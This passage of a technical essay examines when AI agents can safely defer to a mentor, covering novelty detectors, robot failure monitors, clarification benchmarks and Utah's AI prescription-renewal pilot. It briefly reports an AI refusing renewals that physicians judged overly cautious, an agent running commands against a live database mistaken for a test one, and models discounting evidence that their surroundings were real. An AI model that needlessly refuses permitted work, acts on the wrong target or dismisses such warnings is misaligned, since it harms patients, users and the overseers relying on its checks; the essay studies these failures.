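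Whether local generalization holds also depends on which harms count as catastrophes. Suppose that at the cut-off, a full dose of blood thinner carries a 2% risk of a fatal bleed and a 1% risk of a fatal stroke, while a reduced dose carries a 1% risk of a fatal bleed and a 2% risk of a fatal stroke. If the hospital counts both harms, the two doses are equally safe. If it counts only bleeds, because the drug causes those directly, then giving a patient the dose meant for a nearly identical patient across the cut-off changes the risk by one percentage point, and local generalization fails. A mentor who balances several harms satisfies the assumption for their total but not necessarily for each harm alone.

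### Commands that differ by one character

In software, a small difference in text can have severe consequences. A stray space in a delete command can split one folder's path into two targets, the second of which may be the whole disk. When a coding agent asks a mentor to approve commands, the proposed command is part of the situation. The mentor would approve the intended command and refuse the one with the stray space. If the agent sees 10,000 characters of text and distance is the share of characters that differ, the two situations are 0.0001 apart. Without backups, approving the command with the stray space would almost certainly be a catastrophe, so $L$ is about 10,000.

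An agent can also run the same command on a different machine, as when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. The only visible difference between the two may be a few letters in the server's name.

An encoding based on what commands do works better than one based on their text. In the example of a company that sorts commands into 50 types and servers into three groups, the designer can place all 150 combinations at least 1 apart. Local generalization then holds with $L=1$, and so does the stricter version, because total variation can't exceed 1. Software is easier than robotics in this respect, because a robot passes through every position between two choices. But the agent can't use similarity to learn about one combination from another, so it has to ask about each separately. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If someone has put a live server in the test group,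 the encoding treats a live reset and a test reset as the same point even though they aren't equally safe, and changing $L$ can't fix this.

Language models often give different answers when someone rewords a question, but this is not evidence for or against local generalization for software agents. The assumption concerns the consequences of taking the mentor's action from one situation in another. An agent that reacts differently to "delete the old logs" and "remove the old logs" may make more wrong proposals, but the right action and its consequences are the same for both requests. An agent whose answers never changed with the wording could still work on a system where a single character determines whether the data survive.

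The exception is a mentor that is a language model, because the assumption includes the mentor's policy. If an AI approver allows a command under one wording and refuses it under another, two almost identical situations get different answers. This violates local generalization when one answer is less safe than the other, as is the case for a command that could erase a live database.

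## Whether the agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation

A good measure of similarity protects no one unless the agent can apply it to the situation in front of it. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent has a distance oracle for this. When the agent proposes an action $\tilde a$ in situation $s_t$, the oracle supplies

$$\min_{(s,a)\in X:\;a=\tilde a}\lVert s_t-s\rVert$$

where $X$ is the store of earlier queries with the mentor's answers. This is the distance to the nearest stored situation in which the mentor chose the proposed action, which the agent compares with the threshold $\varepsilon$.

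Plaut and colleagues argue that supplying this one number is easier than building a suitable encoding. But supplying it would require a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a "major open problem". They suggest that later work use a more realistic model of detection.

### How accurate the oracle has to be

Plaut and colleagues don't work out what happens when the oracle is slightly wrong, but their proof shows that some errors do much less harm than others.

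Suppose every measured distance is within a factor $c$ of the true one. A designer can then lower the threshold from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/c$, so that any situation the agent treats as familiar is truly within $\varepsilon$ of a stored one and the safety bound is unchanged. The agent asks more often, because two situations it asks about may now be as little as $\varepsilon/c^2$ apart. The number of questions needed to cover an $n$-dimensional space can grow by a factor of $c^{2n}$, which is 64 when distances in three dimensions are off by up to a factor of two. This increase is large, but it doesn't grow with the horizon, so the guarantee still holds.

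Occasional gross errors are worse. Suppose that, when the agent's proposal is wrong and the situation is unfamiliar, the detector fails to notice with probability $m$. In the worst case, each such miss is fatal. The bound is then the one for late answers, with $m$ in place of the share that come too late:

$$\text{added risk}\;\le\;(L\varepsilon+m)\times(\text{number of mistakes})$$

In the earlier example with 30 mistakes, a detector that misses one case in 1,000 doubles the added risk from three percentage points to six. One that misses 9% allows up to 2.7 fatal misses on average, so the bound guarantees nothing. If only one wrong action in ten could be fatal, the tolerable miss rate would rise tenfold, but only to about 1%.

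Each false alarm makes the agent ask one unnecessary question. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar situations, the agent asks about 50,000 unnecessary questions in a million decisions. This rate doesn't fall over time, so the number of questions grows in proportion to the horizon and the agent never becomes self-sufficient. Changing the threshold to reduce false alarms makes the detector miss more unfamiliar situations.

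### Substitutes for the oracle

The easiest substitute is a confidence score. A neural network that chooses between actions usually gives each a probability. A designer can have the agent ask for help when the highest probability is low, when the top two are close, or when the probabilities are spread over many actions (high entropy). For example, the agent would ask if it gave the full dose 51% and the reduced dose 49%, but not if it gave the full dose 99%. This works only if the network assigns less confident probabilities in situations unlike its training data, which ordinary training does nothing to ensure.

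An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. They tend to agree on inputs like those in their training data and to differ elsewhere, so the agent can ask for help when they disagree. Random network distillation instead trains one network on familiar data to reproduce the outputs of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The gap between their outputs tends to widen on unfamiliar inputs, so it can serve as a similar signal.

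Other detectors measure distances between internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores a new input by its distance from that point.

Unlike the oracle, most such novelty scores do not depend on the proposed action. If the agent proposes a reduced dose for a patient who resembles hundreds of earlier patients, all of whom received a full dose, a novelty detector of this kind would classify the patient as familiar and let the agent proceed. A designer could fix this by training a separate detector for each action, using only the situations in which the mentor chose that action.

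#### What calibration guarantees

Turning a score into a detector requires choosing the level that triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction is a popular way to choose it because it comes with a proof that bounds the false-alarm rate. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a simple case, setting the threshold at the highest score across 19 successful runs. If another successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

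This limits false alarms, but the safety proof needs a limit on misses. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy the 5% limit while missing about 95% of failures. To limit misses in the same way, a designer would need a representative sample of failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) explains that producing failures often endangers the robot and its surroundings, and that there are too many kinds to collect.

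The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Unfamiliar situations by definition don't, so the limit on false alarms may fail there too.

### An agent that had learned the wrong goal

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests several of these substitutes in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the far right during training, an agent learns to run to the right end instead of looking for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduces this effect and finds that more varied training prevents it. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later coped with coins anywhere in the level.

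Trinh and colleagues kept the narrow training but gave the agent a mentor, a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. At each step of a test level, a trigger determined whether the first agent acted or asked the mentor for an action. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and anything else earned none. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared triggers at equal rates of asking, so that no trigger could score higher just because the agent asked more often.

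Five of the triggers used the agent's confidence in its actions, and they performed about equally well. All five beat having no help, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it came to the coin in the middle of the level. These triggers therefore usually detected the problem after the agent had missed the coin.

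Deep SVDD did better with the agent's internal representation of the scene than with the screen image, where it barely beat the confidence scores. Trinh and colleagues suggest that a coin covers too few pixels to stand out.

Asking the mentor for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat asking based on confidence scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD. This is probably because the agent asked throughout the level, so the mentor could steer it before it passed the coin. With Deep SVDD on the internal representation, the agent also asked throughout the level, but its requests did not correlate with the coin's appearance.

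To find out how good a trigger could be, the researchers trained two on the test levels, which a real designer couldn't do. Both far outperformed every practical trigger. The one that used the screen image requested help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used only the agent's internal representation requested help at 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't contain the coin. If so, a detector that reads only this representation can't detect a misplaced coin, whatever its threshold.

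Unlike the agent in the theorems, the CoinRun agent learned from rewards and never from the mentor's answers. An agent that had to predict a mentor who heads for the coin would have a reason to represent the coin. Asking for help at random also looks better in CoinRun than it would where one decision can be fatal, because help at many different points can put the CoinRun agent back on course. If a single command would erase a database, an agent that asks about a random 10% of commands would run that one without asking nine times out of ten.

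### Twenty-three methods in 19 environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to three grid mazes, 11 video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. In each, a novice agent that had mastered one set of tasks faced a different set and could hand control to an expert and later take it back. The novice had trained without the expert. The study compared 23 methods for deciding which of the two should act, producing more than 2,600 policies. Each step under the expert's control carried a penalty, which ranged from low levels up to one at which using the expert all the time would leave almost no reward. The results across penalty levels were combined into one score.

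A designer who has no access to the test tasks still has to choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues simulated the test using only the training tasks. A deliberately undertrained agent stood in for the novice, and the real novice stood in for the expert. Methods tuned this way came out ahead in 14 of the 19 environments. But the researchers had excluded environments where they couldn't make the simulation realistic enough, so this figure may overstate how well the approach works.

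No method came first in more than three environments. Asking the expert at random, at a rate tuned in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten. In many environments, especially the video games and robot tasks, the best practical method performed far worse than a policy trained directly on the test tasks with the expert.

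Danesh and colleagues then looked for the cause of this gap. Choosing among the same candidate policies by real test results instead of the rehearsal barely changed performance in most environments, though CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. Replacing the candidates with policies trained on the test tasks raised performance substantially in ten environments. So the main weakness was the candidates' simplicity, since most of them compare a single score with a threshold. Among the replacements, those given the raw observations beat those given only the novice's internal information in 15 environments, which fits the finding about the coin.

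*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the version published later that year, calls the problem YRC-0 and keeps the condition that the agent never interacts with the expert in training. This is stricter than the theorems, which let the agent learn from the mentor's answers from its first decision. Some of the gap might therefore close in deployment. The benchmark is more lenient in another respect, because it measures average reward minus a penalty for help. A method can score well and still miss the rare situation in which a mistake is fatal.

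### Robots that work from cameras

Many recent robots learn to imitate demonstrations and act on camera images. Researchers who build detectors for these robots usually try to predict whether the current attempt at a task will fail. This is more useful than detecting novelty alone, since a robot can often cope with a new object or different lighting.

Römer and colleagues combine two signals. The first, random network distillation, measures how unfamiliar the recent images are. The second is the entropy of many possible plans that the robot generates for its next movements. Plans can differ for good reasons, as when the robot could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but those plans form two clear groups and so have lower entropy than plans scattered in every direction.

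The detector was tested on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. It learned from 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. The table gives average results for three kinds of threshold under two alarm rules, one that requires both signals to be high and one that requires only either of them to be.

| Alarm when | Kind of threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
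|---|---|---|---|
| both signals are high | conformal, varies during the run | 72% | 16% |
| both signals are high | conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
| both signals are high | simple, varies during the run | 91% | 35% |
| either signal is high | conformal, varies during the run | 98% | 82% |
| either signal is high | conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |
| either signal is high | simple, varies during the run | 100% | 95% |

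Römer and colleagues prefer the version that catches 91% of failures and warns about 30% of the way through the time allowed. If 1% of runs would otherwise fail, only about one in 39 of its alarms would be real. This version uses the simple threshold, which the proven limit on false alarms doesn't cover. Where the limit does apply, it was set at 1% to 10% of successful runs, but the detector flagged 13% and 16% of them. One probable reason is that the tests included successful runs under altered conditions, and the limit covers only familiar ones. The researchers also trained and calibrated the detector on the same runs, which strictly violates the proof's assumptions.

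#### When the conditions change

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that estimates the likelihood of failure from the internal features of a general-purpose robot model, and tests it on tasks that it hadn't seen in training. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a detector becomes unreliable when clutter, lighting or the wording of an instruction differs from the calibration runs. Its remedy is to include altered runs, with extra objects on the table or a paraphrased instruction, in both training and calibration.

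The scores here are F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. On a real robot running the model π0, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, averaged over nine settings. A detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because the robot failed in more than half of the runs. With another model, π0-FAST, SAFE scored 0.75 and SAFECAST 0.81, while always predicting failure would have scored 0.77. Constant alarms are useless in practice, so F1 is a poor guide to which detector to choose, but 0.41 is still a weak score. The remedy helps only against changes similar to those the designers thought to include.

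Other results look far better. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) separates a robot model's internal activity into features that can be named, such as "gripper closing next". Its detector raises an alarm when these features depart from their usual pattern in successful runs. With the robot model π0.5, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.991, where 1 means perfect separation of failures from successes and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector that read the same activity without separating it into features reached 0.988 and raised twice as many false alarms. AUROC covers all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show what share of failures a detector with one fixed threshold would miss. The features also help explain an alarm. If the robot is about to close its gripper while the feature for "gripper near bowl" is inactive,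 an engineer can tell that it decided to close the gripper too early and did not simply misjudge where the bowl was.

#### Whether the alarm comes in time

The theorems require the alarm to come before the harmful action, but some robot detectors raise it too late, when it may help the robot stop but can't prevent the harm. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that the detector SAFE can't detect a failure until it happens. ActProbe itself uses only the robot's planned movements. It measures how large they are and how much each plan contradicts the one before, and it raises alarms before a failure is visible. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor, Sentinel, that also checks whether successive plans are consistent and has a vision-language model judge from video whether the robot is making progress. Römer and colleagues object that methods based on vision-language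 models raise an alarm only after an error is visible.

The study of surgical robots evaluates ten failed runs per type of failure on its real robot, so even a detector that caught all ten could have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 failures without a miss. The version that Römer and colleagues prefer missed 9% of failures, about 90 times that rate. The comparison is rough because a failed run is not the same as a catastrophe, but a gap this wide leaves little hope of an approximate guarantee for robots that act on camera images.

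### Clinical systems that pass cases on

Clinical systems can pass difficult cases to a doctor, and the best-known large test of this is in breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. This found more cancers than the usual practice of two readings for everyone, with about 44% fewer readings.

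The trial supports routing images by risk, which is different from routing them by unfamiliarity. The software may give a low score to a tumour unlike anything in its training data, and low-scoring images get less human attention. The oracle would instead treat any unfamiliar image as a reason to ask, however harmless it seemed. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every image, so a person could still catch such a tumour. A system that cleared low-scoring images without a radiologist would need a separate check for unfamiliar ones, and the trial doesn't show how well that check would work.

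Language models that advise patients also have difficulty telling important differences from trivial ones. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the style of patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors and extra spaces or by making the tone more hesitant or dramatic. The models then more often advised patients to manage their condition at home.

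A message with typing errors describes the same patient as the correctly spelled version, so any sensible measure of distance should place the two close together. If a model gives different advice for them, its internal representation has probably separated them. A detector that uses that representation may then flag a message as unfamiliar because of its spelling. It may also miss a short phrase such as "I stopped taking my tablets", which changes few words but can reverse the right advice. A designer could correct the spelling and extract the symptoms into a form before the model processes them. This would remove much of the irrelevant variation, if the extraction kept the phrase about the tablets.

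### When software agents ask

For software agents, researchers mostly study missing information. The instruction "restart the server" is familiar, but an agent that has access to three servers should notice that it doesn't know which one the user means.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests this with 69 families of server-maintenance tasks based on real incidents. The benchmark varies how clearly the instruction states the goal, how clearly it identifies the target and how much damage it suggests an action could do. The environment and the safe action stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the instruction. The researchers ran five configurations of the coding agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. Unclear targets were the main cause of actions on the wrong target. Hints about possible damage had only a weak effect.

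The agent of Plaut and colleagues also ignores how much damage is possible when it decides whether to ask. This works because it asks in every unfamiliar situation. A coding agent that guesses the target lacks that protection, so it needs to be more careful as the possible damage grows.

Training can make agents ask more reliably. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its agent asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, the highest rate among the methods it compares, and decides correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, vague and clear. This is useful in an assistant, but the agent still fails to ask about roughly one vague instruction in seven. At that rate, if one instruction in 1,000 is dangerously vague, an agent that carries out 10,000 instructions would fail to ask about one or two of the dangerous ones.

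*Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model, CLARITI, to ask about facts that affect a programming task and that the user can probably supply. CLARITI solves 36.8% of tasks, about as many as GPT-5, but asks an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The paper also finds that performance often levels off or falls as the number of questions rises. The theorems leave out this problem because they assume that every question gets a correct answer, whereas a user may not know, for example, which branch of the code is live.

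#### What counts as asking

Benchmarks differ in what they reward, and a high rate of asking can mean several things. *ClarEval* (2026) removes essential details from programming problems and tells the agent in advance to ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. This measures whether an agent can find missing details when told to look for them, but agents in deployment often get no such reminder. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes two other benchmarks. LHAW has 285 tasks with missing information, and models differ widely in how they seek clarification on them. HiL-Bench penalizes both unnecessary questions and failures to ask.

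*AM-Bench* (2026) counts only explicit requests to the user, so an agent that notes its uncertainty only in private reasoning gets no credit. That is right for the present purpose, because a mentor can't answer a question the agent hasn't asked. But a request counts even if the agent carries on without waiting for the reply. To estimate how much clarification would help, *AM-Bench* gives each run that contains a request the average result of runs with complete instructions, as if every request had obtained everything the agent needed. Under the theorems, a question followed by immediate action is not a query, and the agent has no more protection than if it hadn't asked.

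An agent can also have the relevant evidence and give it too little weight. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the company's models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A better detector would not be enough if the model could still dismiss its warnings. A separate program would have to stop the agent whenever the detector fired.

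### Where distance is easy to compute

Detecting an unfamiliar situation is difficult mainly because a network has to process images and free text before they can be compared. When a few recorded values describe the whole situation, the agent can compute the distance between situations exactly. An insulin pump that records glucose, insulin and food can quickly find the nearest earlier case with the same proposed dose. Sensor errors don't make this distance wrong if the mentor uses the same readings, because the reading is then part of the situation and its possible error is part of the risk. The calculation can't detect anything outside the record, such as an infection that makes the patient less sensitive to insulin. But for routine corrections with complete records, the distance oracle is a realistic assumption.

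A dosing system that uses a short list of laboratory values can also detect immediately that a patient's kidney function is outside the range of all earlier patients, but a model that reads the doctor's notes has no such simple test.

For the company that sorts its commands and servers into 150 combinations, the oracle is a table that shows whether the mentor has already answered for each one. Anything that fits no group, such as an unknown command or a server missing from the inventory, counts as unfamiliar. The agent then asks the mentor about it instead of treating it as familiar, although wrong labels remain a danger. Such a table could support an approximate guarantee for a narrow maintenance agent, but not for one that writes and runs arbitrary programs, because a program of a familiar type can do almost anything.

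A robotaxi can use such exact checks for part of its situation, comparing its position with the boundary of its mapped area and its speed with the range of speeds it has driven at before. But it perceives a road worker's gesture only through a camera and a neural network, so to recognise that a gesture is unfamiliar, it depends on the same kinds of detector that missed failures in the robot tests.

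## How many questions the guarantee requires

The agent still has to ask enough questions to learn, even if every assumption so far holds: the mentor is safe, prompt and predictable; similar situations call for similar actions; and the agent measures distances exactly. Plaut and colleagues prove that the share of decisions needing a question goes to zero as the horizon grows, but they concede that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when situations have many dimensions.

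### What the bounds amount to

Ignoring constants, the share is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The bound on added risk shrinks at the same rate. Reducing the share to 10% requires a horizon of $T=10^{2n+2}$.

| Dimensions | Example | Share for 100 million decisions | Decisions needed for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | position along a corridor | 1% | $10^4$ |
| 3 | position of a drone | 10% | $10^8$ |
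| 7 | joint angles of a robot arm | 32% | $10^{16}$ |
| 20 | a patient's laboratory values | 64% | $10^{42}$ |
| 100 | outputs of a small neural network | 91% | $10^{202}$ |

A robot arm that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 million in about four months, but it would need 32 million years to make $10^{16}$. A million arms that shared their mentor's answers could reach that number in 32 years. Together, they would ask an average of a million questions a second.

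The insulin pump, which came closest to satisfying the earlier assumptions, does only a little better. If four numbers describe its situation and it makes a decision every five minutes, it makes about 105,000 decisions a year. By the formula, 31% of those decisions would require a question, or about 90 questions a day. Pooling the answers for 1,000 patients would reduce this to about 45 a day for each patient, if the same answers suited all of them.

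### Why a longer horizon means more questions at first

The threshold for familiarity, $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$, shrinks as the horizon grows, so an agent with more decisions ahead of it treats fewer situations as familiar.

Suppose situations fall evenly along a line of length 1. An agent set for 10,000 decisions uses a threshold of 0.01, while one set for 100 million uses 0.0001. If both always propose the right action, the first agent asks about roughly 1,100 of its 10,000 decisions. The second asks about roughly 4,800 of its first 10,000, because it will rely on the answers for far longer and so needs a denser set of them.

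The long-horizon agent's question rate later settles at about 1% and falls no further, because the random training questions come with the same probability at every decision. For the robot arm, with a horizon of 100 million, that probability is 32%. The share of decisions on which an agent asks a question goes to zero only across agents with longer and longer horizons, so no single agent gradually stops needing its mentor. If the mix of situations never changed, a designer could put all the training questions at the start. The theorem also covers changing mixes, where the agent needs the later questions.

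Plaut and colleagues say that standard "doubling" methods remove the need to know the horizon. The agent starts with a short horizon and restarts with one twice as long whenever it runs out. This works for a loss that is allowed to keep growing, but it can't make the total added risk go to zero, because the risk taken in the first run remains however long the later runs are. A long first run can still keep the total small. On a line, ignoring logarithms, each run's bound is 16% smaller than the one before, and the bounds add up to about six times the first.

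### What the constants add

The full bounds also depend on $L$, on the richness of the policy class, on the smoothness of the situations and on the diameter of the region they occupy. A designer can remove the diameter by choosing a unit of distance in which the two most different situations are 1 apart. But a larger unit raises $L$ in proportion, so it lowers the bound on questions and raises the bound on risk. To offset a doubling of $L$, the horizon has to be 16 times as long on a line and 65,536 times as long for the robot arm.

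The bound on added risk grows by a factor of about $d\log T+1/\sigma$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the policy class, $T$ is the number of decisions, and $\sigma$ is the smoothness of the situations. With $d=10$, 100 million decisions, and the best possible smoothness ($\sigma=1$), this factor is about 185. It raises the 1% bound for a line to 185%, which guarantees nothing.

That is partly because of how Plaut and colleagues divide the agent's effort. Their settings make questions and risk fall together, but a designer who can allow more questions can reduce the risk further. The table applies the formulas from the proof to an agent that spends 10% of its 100 million decisions on random training questions and up to another 10% on unfamiliar situations, and to a case where each share is 25%. It assumes $L=1$, a region of diameter 1 and a VC dimension of 10, and still leaves out constant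 factors.

| Dimensions | Bound on added risk, asking about 20% of decisions | Asking about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 51% | 14% |
| 3 | 750% | 230% |

With these settings, the guarantee is useful in one dimension, weak in two and vacuous in three. The earlier algorithm of Plaut and colleagues also reduces risk by asking more questions. Ignoring constants, its bounds for the robot arm are 54% for questions and 29% for added risk, compared with 32% for both in the later paper. Both pairs of bounds are too high to be practical.

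### Why practice might need fewer questions

All these figures are upper limits for the worst case, in which every mistake does as much harm as local generalization allows and the agent needs answers from all over the region. An agent that keeps meeting the same few kinds of situation needs to ask far fewer questions. For the company with 150 combinations of commands and servers, 150 questions are enough, whether the agent runs a thousand commands or 100 million.

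Still, the heavy dependence on dimension is probably not specific to this proof. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained a regret bound with the same exponent for worlds where every error is recoverable. The dependence seems to come from learning by similarity in many dimensions rather than from permanent mistakes.

#### Data that occupy fewer dimensions

More hopefully, situations may vary along far fewer dimensions than their encoding has. A camera image of a seven-jointed robot arm contains millions of pixel values, but if nothing else in the scene changes, the seven joint angles determine all of them. The images then lie on a seven-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images, so the agent only has to cover that surface.

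Each quantity that can vary adds a dimension. A mug on the table adds three, two for its position and one for the direction of its handle. That makes ten dimensions, and the formula then gives a share of 43% over 100 million decisions. A street with 12 other road users, each with a position, speed and direction, has at least 48 dimensions, and the share rises to 83%. A low effective dimension is therefore plausible for one machine in controlled surroundings but much less so for a robotaxi. For a software agent that reads email, it is hard even to list the quantities to count.

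The agent benefits from a low effective dimension only if the designer enters that dimension as $n$ in its settings, and the designer may not know it. If the designer enters the number of pixels instead, the agent asks random questions at nearly every decision, however simple the images are. A guess that is too low keeps the agent within the proof's bound on added risk, because the bound depends on the number entered and not on the true dimension. The threshold is then stricter than planned, so the agent treats more situations as unfamiliar and asks too often. A designer could therefore start with a low guess and watch how often the agent asks.

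#### Starting from past records

Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with offline data, such as records of the mentor's past decisions, would remove the need to cover the whole space with questions and could significantly improve the bounds.

With a horizon of 100 million, the threshold for the robot arm is a tenth of the region's diameter, so covering the region takes roughly ten million answers. A person steering the arm at ten decisions a second would produce that many in about 278 hours. If the records of those decisions came from the same mix of situations that the agent will face, they could also replace about as many random training questions.

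But recordings of ordinary work mostly cover ordinary positions, whereas the calculation assumes an even spread. The agent would still have to ask the mentor in unusual positions, where the mentor's time is best spent anyway. The recorded mentor must also follow the same rule as the mentor who will answer later, and the records must include everything the recorded mentor saw. Recordings of one person steering can meet these conditions, but a hospital's old prescriptions mostly can't, because many doctors wrote them, partly based on facts that nobody recorded.

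### How deployed systems reduce supervision

In practice, companies reduce supervision on much simpler schedules. A robotaxi company usually starts in a new city with a trained driver behind the wheel. It then removes the driver while only employees ride, and admits the public once it is satisfied with the cars' record. Remote assistants remain after the driver is removed.

Utah has a written schedule of this kind for medicine. Since January 2026, the AI service Doctronic has handled requests there to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10%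 of renewals each month.

Accounts of the schedule differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine need a doctor's review, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also describes a count per category. The agreement allows the state to amend the plan in writing, so the rule may have changed. The difference matters because the agreement lists 192 medicines. A single count for all of them would average little more than one review per medicine, while a count per category would cover the first 250 renewals of blood thinners alone.

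#### Results so far

The pilot has moved slowly. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the state's medical licensing board, which had asked for the programme to be suspended, that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

Fierce Healthcare also gives results for the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The figure rises to 97% if it includes cases where a second reviewer found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and a co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more.

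About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Nonalgorithmic summarizes later data on 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. Even if physicians had reviewed all 2,317 requests, those 13 would amount to more than one in 200.

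In a second Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, passing each phase depends on performance as well as the number of requests. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires the rate of agreement between physicians and the AI to be above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000. Legion can therefore pass with up to four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second, regardless of what they are about.

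#### Counting cases or measuring distance

The agent in the theorems would taper its questions differently, sending a renewal to a physician whenever no sufficiently similar patient had received the same decision from a physician, however many patients had come before. Utah's schedule requires a review before the prescription goes out for the 250th patient, even if 50 nearly identical patients came earlier, but does not require one for the 251st, even if that patient is unlike any before.

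Doctronic's list includes both sildenafil and the nitrate nitroglycerin, which are dangerous together. The first patient to take both could easily arrive after the 250th. Even then, the agreement requires the AI to check for drug interactions at every renewal and to pass a case to a physician if it raises safety concerns, contains conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines. These rules partly substitute for a distance oracle, but only for dangers that somebody has foreseen, and they don't compare the patient with those whom physicians have already reviewed. They also depend on the information available to the AI, and researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic say public documents do not show that it has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

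Counting by category brings the schedule slightly closer to the theorems, because it treats a new group of medicines as unfamiliar. Bringing back safety drivers when a robotaxi company enters a new city has the same effect. But the groups are very coarse. If the patients in one group differ in five measurements, 250 reviews cover each combination of low, medium and high values about once.

A track record has the great advantage of working for any number of dimensions. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 1,250 patients, the true rate would be below about 0.24%, at 95% confidence, whether five facts or 500 described each patient. Nobody would need an encoding or a value for $L$. But the estimate is an average over the patients who happened to come, so it supports a forecast only while the mix of patients, the medicines and the software stay much the same. If the company tunes the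 system to approve more renewals, the earlier reviews no longer apply.

As with a mentor, showing a 99% chance of no catastrophe over a series of decisions takes a record about 300 times as long as the series, so Utah would have to review about 300 renewals for every one it wanted to leave unsupervised. The theorems guarantee safety with fewer questions than decisions, which no track record can do by itself, but only because they assume that each answer also holds for nearby situations.

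## Whether mistakes can be undone and stopping is safe

Some guarantees don't require a mentor to answer the agent's questions. They assume instead that someone resets the agent after each attempt, that the agent already knows a safe policy, or that it has a fallback action, such as stopping, that never does harm.

### A safe policy to start from

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to the usual reward. For example, a delivery robot might earn reward for delivering parcels and incur cost for collisions. The agent works in episodes of $H$ steps, and the reward and cost at each step are both between 0 and 1. The expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit $\tau$. After each episode, the agent returns to a starting state.

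Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the agent a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost $c^0$ is below the limit $\tau$. The agent isn't told what other actions cost or where they lead. It repeats the safe policy until its estimate of that policy's cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, falls below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $\tau$. Then, among all policies whose cost estimate plus margin is within the limit, it runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. The margins shrink as data accumulate, so more policies qualify. With a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Regret over $K$ episodes grows only about as fast as $\sqrt K$.

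The gap between $c^0$ and $\tau$ is what leaves room to explore. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, the limit is 1%, and the safe policy collides in 0.5% of episodes. The agent can then run a completely untested policy with probability $p$ as long as

$$0.005\,(1-p)+p\le0.01$$

which allows about one episode in 200. Even if the untested policy always crashes, the average stays within the limit. The proof of zero violation in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind.

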